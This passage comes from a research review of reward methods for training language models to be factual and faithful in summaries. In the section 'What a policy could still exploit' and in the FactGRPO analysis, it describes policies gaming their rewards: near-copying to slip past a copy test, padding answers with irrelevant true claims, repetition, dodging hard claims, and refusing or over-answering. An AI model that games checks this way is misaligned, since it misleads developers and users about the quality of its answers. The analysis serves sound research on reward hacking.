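The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because the policy hardly answers anything, so the error rate on its own is as easy to exploit as the reward. Only Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate without more copying, emptier sentences, shorter answers or more refusals in any of the 20 combinations.

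Removing the copy test raised copying to 33.3%, above the starting model's level. Removing the test for emptiness raised the error rate on one of the new datasets from 3.7% to 7.5%. Going back to one advantage per answer produced slightly more supported sentences, but raised the error rate on four of the five datasets.

The share of sentences judged wrong fell by less than 2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, because it made few errors to begin with, and from 17.9% to 10.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Human annotators also checked 250 pairs of sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to one dataset, without knowing the source of each sentence. They rejected 33.2% of the sentences from the model before training and 24.8% of those from the trained model, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with 38% in the judge's ratings for the same model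 and dataset.

The 46% increase also overstates how much more information readers get. When a model learns to reword a sentence it would have copied, that counts as a new supported authored sentence, even though the reader learns nothing more from it. Qwen3.5-9B wrote 40% more of these supported authored sentences, but its answers grew by only 12% in words. Where reference answers existed, the models covered 46.8% of the key points in them on average, up from 45.0%. The models do write more of their answers themselves, and more reliably.

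When two language models compared whole answers, their judgments showed no clear difference in quality between the new answers and the starting models' answers, but they chose the new answers more often than those from each other method. Of 75 pairs, annotators preferred the new answer in 22 and the starting model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What a policy could still exploit

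The copy test looks for runs of five copied words, so changing an occasional word defeats it. "The town council decided on Tuesday to shut the Mill Road library during March" follows the source almost word for word, but it contains no such run and counts as fully authored. Pham and colleagues checked for near-copies like this and found fewer than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations. The policies' outputs also didn't cluster just below the threshold for copying. But each policy trained for only one pass over 3,689 questions, and longer training would give it more chances to learn to evade the test.

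A model might also raise its score by repeating itself. None of the tests compares a sentence with the rest of its answer, so making one supported point twice in different words should earn credit twice. The tests don't check whether a sentence is relevant, either. In one example, a model was asked about California's tax on lottery winnings and ended its answer with the payment schedule for jackpots.

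A policy can also raise its score by avoiding difficult claims. Training makes a sentence more likely only if its credit is above the group's average, and stopping has an advantage of zero. If most sentences in a group get a credit of 0.9, a true but difficult claim that the checker accepts with a probability of 0.75 gets 0.58 and becomes less likely. The policy's answers did not get shorter, but it may have filled them with easier claims. The reported measures can't rule this out, because they count supported sentences but don't measure how informative each one is.

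The most visible side effect was that the models almost stopped refusing to answer. A refusal gets no credit when the checker finds it empty or unsupported, while an answer with some supported sentences usually gets some. Before training, 85% of refusals were to questions that the passages didn't answer. After training, the models answered most of those questions, but the judge usually preferred the original refusals. Similarly, a reward based only on supported sentences would not train a summariser to report an unreadable or irrelevant source instead of summarising it anyway.

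## Whether the gains hold, and what they cost in other qualities

Researchers usually measure the gains from their own methods, on benchmarks they have chosen. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt five published methods and compared them on the same tests. All five target factuality in the strict sense, in answers to questions without a source document. Like several of the summarisation studies, four of them take at least part of their training signal from a fact-checker that splits an answer into claims.

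### Five methods, rebuilt by other people

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) identify the prompts that call for facts and fine-tune the policy on its own answers to them. They then run DPO on pairs ranked by a fact-checker, mixed with ordinary comparisons of how well answers follow instructions.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. A fact-checker marks both whole answers and individual sentences, and the training data also include general preference data.

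KnowRL uses reinforcement learning to train a model on short questions with known answers. The reward is 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer, plus terms for format and for the facts in the model's reasoning.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with the output of the fact-checker VeriScore as the main reward. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO.

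*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the five papers to train a separate reward model. That model scores a short answer for correctness and takes into account whether the policy seems to know the answer. A final stage corrects answers using Wikipedia passages.

The table compares published results with those Amatya and colleagues got by following each paper's setup as closely as they could. F1 combines a measure of how many facts an answer gives with the share of its claims that are supported.

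| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Factual precision of biographies, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Factual precision of biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
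| FAITH, without the Wikipedia stage | Precision on questions it should know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Researchers who tried to reproduce FLAME count its factual gain as reproduced because their final score, 54.2, is higher than the published 47.9. But their version of standard training also scored higher than the published one, and FLAME's gain over it was less than half the published gain. Ordinary fine-tuning alone scored 53.9, so FLAME mainly avoided the drop to 51.6 that standard DPO caused. Their results did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. They had to replace reward models that were never released and a judge that OpenAI had retired, and either change could explain part of the difference from the published results.

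The released FactAlign model beat its base model by 2.7 points of F1 and made 19% fewer unsupported claims. The retrained model got worse, which Amatya and colleagues attribute to leaving out the general preference data. The original paper also reports a slightly lower score without those data.

KnowRL's accuracy gain reproduced, but it came from answering very few questions, not from greater knowledge. The accuracy figure excludes questions that the model declines. Out of 500 questions, the starting model attempted about 449 and got nine right, while the trained model attempted 35 and got two right. The reward encourages declining. If the policy has a chance $p$ of being right, attempting an answer earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, which is more than the 1 point for declining only when $p$ is above two-thirds. Declining is sensible when a model would be wrong 98% of the time.

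FAITH has the reverse problem. The reward formula that Dong and colleagues published starts with a number that depends only on how well the policy seems to know the subject of the question, then adds 1 if the answer is correct. The starting number is the same for every answer to a question, so a refusal gets the same reward as a wrong answer. In the reproduction, the policy almost never declined to answer, although a separate estimator had classed 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as ones the policy did not know.

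FactGRPO ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, so its small gain is weak evidence about the full method.

### One model and one set of tests

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models with the same questions, judge and fact-checker. The precision and F1 figures below are for biographies and give no credit for true but irrelevant claims. For SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which consist of short questions, the table gives accuracy over all questions, including those a model declined to answer.

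| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | F1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 | 3.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 29.4% | 0.324 | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 28.4% | 0.326 | 3.2% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 23.7% | 0.291 | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 30.1% | 0.342 | 5.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.2% | 0.036 | 4.9% | 17.0% |

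None of the five methods significantly beat the untrained model overall or on a fourth set of general factual prompts. Two individual measures did improve significantly. FAITH's precision on biographies rose, but its biographies were about three words long. Dong and colleagues define FAITH's task as giving short answers, so biographies are arguably outside what it was built for. FactGRPO's F1 rose by 0.017. F1 requires a target number of facts, and the gain was significant with the target of 20 used here but not with a target of 23.

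Amatya and colleagues' tests were too limited to show that the methods do not work. They trained small adapters instead of the full model, trained each method once, and stopped FactGRPO after 400 steps. They also left out FAITH's Wikipedia stage, which raises the published gain from 1.2 points to about 10. The second stage of training hardly changed the scores for FLAME or for the three methods with both a fine-tuning stage and a reinforcement-learning stage, as one would expect of short runs. FactGRPO's large loss on TruthfulQA was already there after fine-tuning.

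The common benchmark was also unfair to FLAME because it reused answers that Llama 2 70B had written for the earlier reproduction, while FLAME's main idea is to train a model on its own answers. In a pilot study on biographies, Lin and colleagues had found that DPO gave a precision of 41.6% when both answers in each pair came from the policy. Precision was only 23.5% when the better answer came from a version of the model that could look things up, even though those answers were more accurate. They suggest that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it doesn't know.

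These methods don't seem to give an easy, dependable gain on a model that developers have already tuned well. The results apply less to summaries, where the prompt contains the facts.

### Credit for true but irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the rewards, and FactGRPO is their clearest case. Its reward for an answer in the right format is

$$R=\frac{S}{1+T}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J$$

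where VeriScore finds $T$ claims in the answer and supports $S$ of them. The second term rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 if it does not. The main model in Chen and colleagues' paper used $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$.

An answer with 8 of 10 claims supported gets $8/11=0.73$ from the first term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to $18/21=0.86$. The gain of 0.13 is more than the 0.1 that $J$ contributes, so the padded answer scores higher even if the padding loses the judge's preference. Long answers gain less from padding. Going from 18 supported claims out of 20 to 28 out of 30 adds only 0.05, so the padded answer would score lower if it lost the judge's preference.

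When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term.

Irrelevant claims of this kind appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across methods that answered at length. Removing credit for such claims also lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies more (6.8 points) than FactGRPO's (4.1). The formula rewards padding, but this short run doesn't show that the policy learned to pad because of it.

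Chen and colleagues themselves provide better evidence, having trained the method at full length with different terms in the reward. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged the win rates.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
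| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When the reward measured only precision, the policy stated more facts than before but still lost more comparisons than it won. Rewarding detail as well raised precision but lowered the win rate. In the answers, Chen and colleagues found that the policy had added general statements that were true and easy to support but had little to do with the question. Adding a relevance term to the reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points.

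No human checked these answers. The final tests also used VeriScore, though a slower version with different underlying models. The gains in precision may therefore be partly specific to VeriScore.

### Scores that depend on the evidence and the judge

Amatya and colleagues found that changing how they measured factuality moved the scores more than any of the five methods improved them. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that answered at length. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web pages had supported. FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

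Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge of short answers changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA. The switch raised the untrained model's measured accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%, a bigger change than the largest improvement from any method, which was 1.9 points. FactGRPO and FAITH showed big losses under both judges.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on such verdicts would lose reward for many true claims, particularly obscure ones that a search fails to confirm.

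Checking summaries doesn't require choosing between Wikipedia and the web as a reference, but the choice of fact-checker still matters, as it did in Liu, Ni and colleagues' work on hospital summaries.

### Summaries trained for one quality at a time

The most direct evidence on how much improving one quality of a summary worsens others comes from *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024). They had 13 models summarise 14,000 documents, from news articles to meeting transcripts. The resulting dataset, FeedSum, contains scores for about 125,000 summaries on faithfulness (the share of sentences free of factual errors), completeness (the share of the document's key facts that the summary covers) and conciseness (the share of sentences that contain a key fact).

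They tried four ways of scoring, turned the scores into comparisons, and trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. The second column shows each method's correlation with people's combined scores for the three qualities. The other columns show the quality of the trained model's summaries.

| Scorer | Agreement with people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
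| Llama 3 8B, one overall score from 1 to 5 | 0.358 | 83.6% | 59.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, one overall score from 1 to 5 | 0.470 | 87.8% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, three scores from 1 to 5 | 0.589 | 88.9% | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, checking each sentence and key fact | 0.649 | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Asking for three scores instead of one improved agreement with people but barely improved the trained model. Song and colleagues attribute this to which models wrote the summaries labeled worse. With three scores from 1 to 5, three older models had written 81% of those summaries, so the label mostly separated old models from new ones. With the detailed checks, the older models had written only 31%, and the model being trained had to learn from differences between good summaries.

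Human raters confirmed the result on 70 summaries from each main version. They judged 90.2% of sentences faithful before training on the detailed checks and 98.0% after.

Next, they kept the detailed checks but built comparisons from one quality only:

| Quality used for the comparisons | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
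| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| All three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Each run did best on the quality it was trained for. Training for conciseness lowered completeness by 9 points, and training for completeness lowered faithfulness by 1.8 points and conciseness by 1.2. Training for faithfulness lowered completeness by only 0.6 points and made summaries much more concise. The faithfulness run scored 3.7 points lower on completeness than the run trained on all three qualities, but slightly higher on faithfulness and conciseness.

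The harm to other qualities is much milder here than in the question-answering studies. One reason may be that the comparisons came from 13 models, and many of their faithful summaries were also full, so leaving things out was not the obvious way to fit the labels. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons also gives a policy less opportunity to learn shortcuts than reinforcement learning does. However, the evaluation used the same kind of automatic check as the training labels, and no people rated the summaries from the single-quality runs.

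Song and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the detailed scores and optimised a policy against it with PPO. The resulting policy scored below the starting model on all three qualities, with 84.2% faithfulness. They suspect that the reward model could not learn to score summaries accurately enough. The PPO run used a different setup, so its results aren't directly comparable with DPO's.

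Song and colleagues also ran DPO on the comparisons that Mishra and colleagues had made by planting errors in hospital summaries. Completeness fell to 52.0%, and the reported average implies that faithfulness fell to about 79%. Song and colleagues attribute these drops to the dataset's small size and narrow subject. Size can't be the main reason, since training on about as many of their own comparisons (5,000) raised faithfulness to 91.3%. The medical subject or the planted errors must account for most of the difference.

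### Truthful and useful summaries of a conversation

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, studied running summaries, which a model rewrites after each turn of a conversation or each new part of a scientific paper. The summary serves as memory for another model that can't see the whole history. The study judged truthfulness and usefulness separately, so a loss in one is visible even when the other improves.

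Their reward has three terms. The task term measures how good the final summary is for its purpose. The prediction term measures how much each summary helps a separately trained model predict what the memory is for, such as the answers to questions about the paper. The grounding term measures how well each new summary $z$ follows from its context $c$, which is the previous summary and the latest text:

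$$r_{\text{ground}}=\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_i\big[\log q(z_i\mid z_{<i},c)-\log q(z_i\mid z_{<i})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the separately trained model's probability for each token. If it gives "March" a probability of 0.8 after reading the library report and 0.1 without it, the word contributes $\ln 8=2.1$. If "May" has a probability of 0.02 with the report and 0.1 without it, it contributes $-1.6$. A supported detail therefore raises the score, and an invented one lowers it. Because the score is an average over tokens, writing "May" instead of "March" lowers it by 0.18 in a summary of 20 tokens but by less than 0.01 in one of 500, the limit for scientific papers. Copied text also scores well, because seeing the source makes it far more probable.

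The table shows results for 500 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 compared each final summary with one from the untrained model and also checked each claim against the conversation.

| Terms in the reward | More useful than untrained | More truthful than untrained | Contradicted claims | Supported claims per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 79.8% | 69.8% | 7.0% | 23.1 |
| Task and prediction | 72.2% | 65.8% | 6.5% | 22.0 |
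| Prediction and grounding | 40.8% | 40.8% | 10.5% | 20.5 |
| All three | 73.8% | 72.4% | 4.3% | 40.3 |

Adding grounding to the other two reward terms made summaries more truthful and slightly more useful. GPT-4.1 still rated the summaries from the task reward alone as the most useful. Jeong and colleagues explain that early in a conversation, a policy trained on the task alone makes plausible guesses about what the user wants, which can be helpful. At the fifth turn, its summaries were more useful than those from the full reward (82.1% against 79.5%) but less truthful (70.5% against 78.6%). From the eighth turn on, the full reward did better on both measures, but that part of the analysis covers only 65 conversations, falling to 12 by the fifteenth turn.

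The guesses made the summaries worse than having none. An assistant that relied on summaries from the task-only policy got an average satisfaction rating of 8.28 out of 10, compared with 8.58 for an assistant with no summary. An assistant that used summaries from the policy trained with the full reward got 8.63. A judge who compares two summaries can evidently overrate a confident but wrong one, which is a reason to doubt some of the usefulness and win-rate figures in other studies.

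Summaries of scientific papers had little room to become more truthful, since at least 97% of their claims were supported in every reinforcement-learning run. The share of supported claims was about 1 point lower with the full reward than with the task-only reward, but the full-reward summaries contained more supported claims in total. A model using them to answer questions about the papers scored 66.4%, compared with 54.4% using the task-only summaries, on a scale that penalises wrong guesses.

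None of the runs used grounding alone, so the study can't show what effect that would have, but it does show that the weight matters. Jeong and colleagues gave grounding about a third of the weight of prediction and reduced both to zero between 45% and 60% of the way through training on papers. When they kept both terms until the end, the score on questions was 57.1%.

### A sole objective or one term among several

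One reading of this evidence is that factuality alone is a poor reward to optimise. Chen and colleagues' precision-only policy lost more comparisons than it won, as did most of the policies that Ye and colleagues trained with two fact-checkers. Other policies learned to copy or refuse.

The damage to other qualities varies a lot, however. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a model that had only been fine-tuned won 27.1% of comparisons with a model trained on ordinary preferences. Adding DPO on factuality alone raised this to 40.8%. So factuality training made the answers more helpful, but not as helpful as ordinary preference training did. In FeedSum, faithfulness training caused almost no loss in the other qualities the study measured.

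The other reading is that a factuality reward is sound as one component of training, provided its weight suits the use. This fits more of the results. When Lin and colleagues trained on both kinds of comparison, the win rate was 51.7%, and the model kept between 50% and 70% of the factual gain from training on factuality alone, depending on the benchmark. But combining rewards doesn't guarantee a factual gain without a loss in other qualities. FLAME combines them, and its win rate in the reproduction was only 37.7%.

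Nor is there a neutral way to set the weights. The FeedSum runs can be ranked by a weighted average of their three scores:

| Run | Equal weights | Half on faithfulness | Half on completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 73.5 | **78.7** | 69.6 |
| Completeness | 64.1 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| Conciseness | **75.4** | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| All three | 73.5 | 78.4 | **70.5** |

Each set of weights has a different winner, sometimes by a small margin. Equal weights favour the summaries that leave out the most key facts. That might suit news alerts, but a doctor reading a patient's history would probably put more weight on completeness, and would also want a very low error rate.

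Larger models also have less to gain, as in Lakara and colleagues' experiments. In FeedSum, training on all three qualities raised Llama 3 8B's faithfulness by 6.7 points but Llama 3 70B's by only 1.9. When the possible gain is this small, losing a few points of completeness is harder to justify, unless a single error in a summary would do serious harm.
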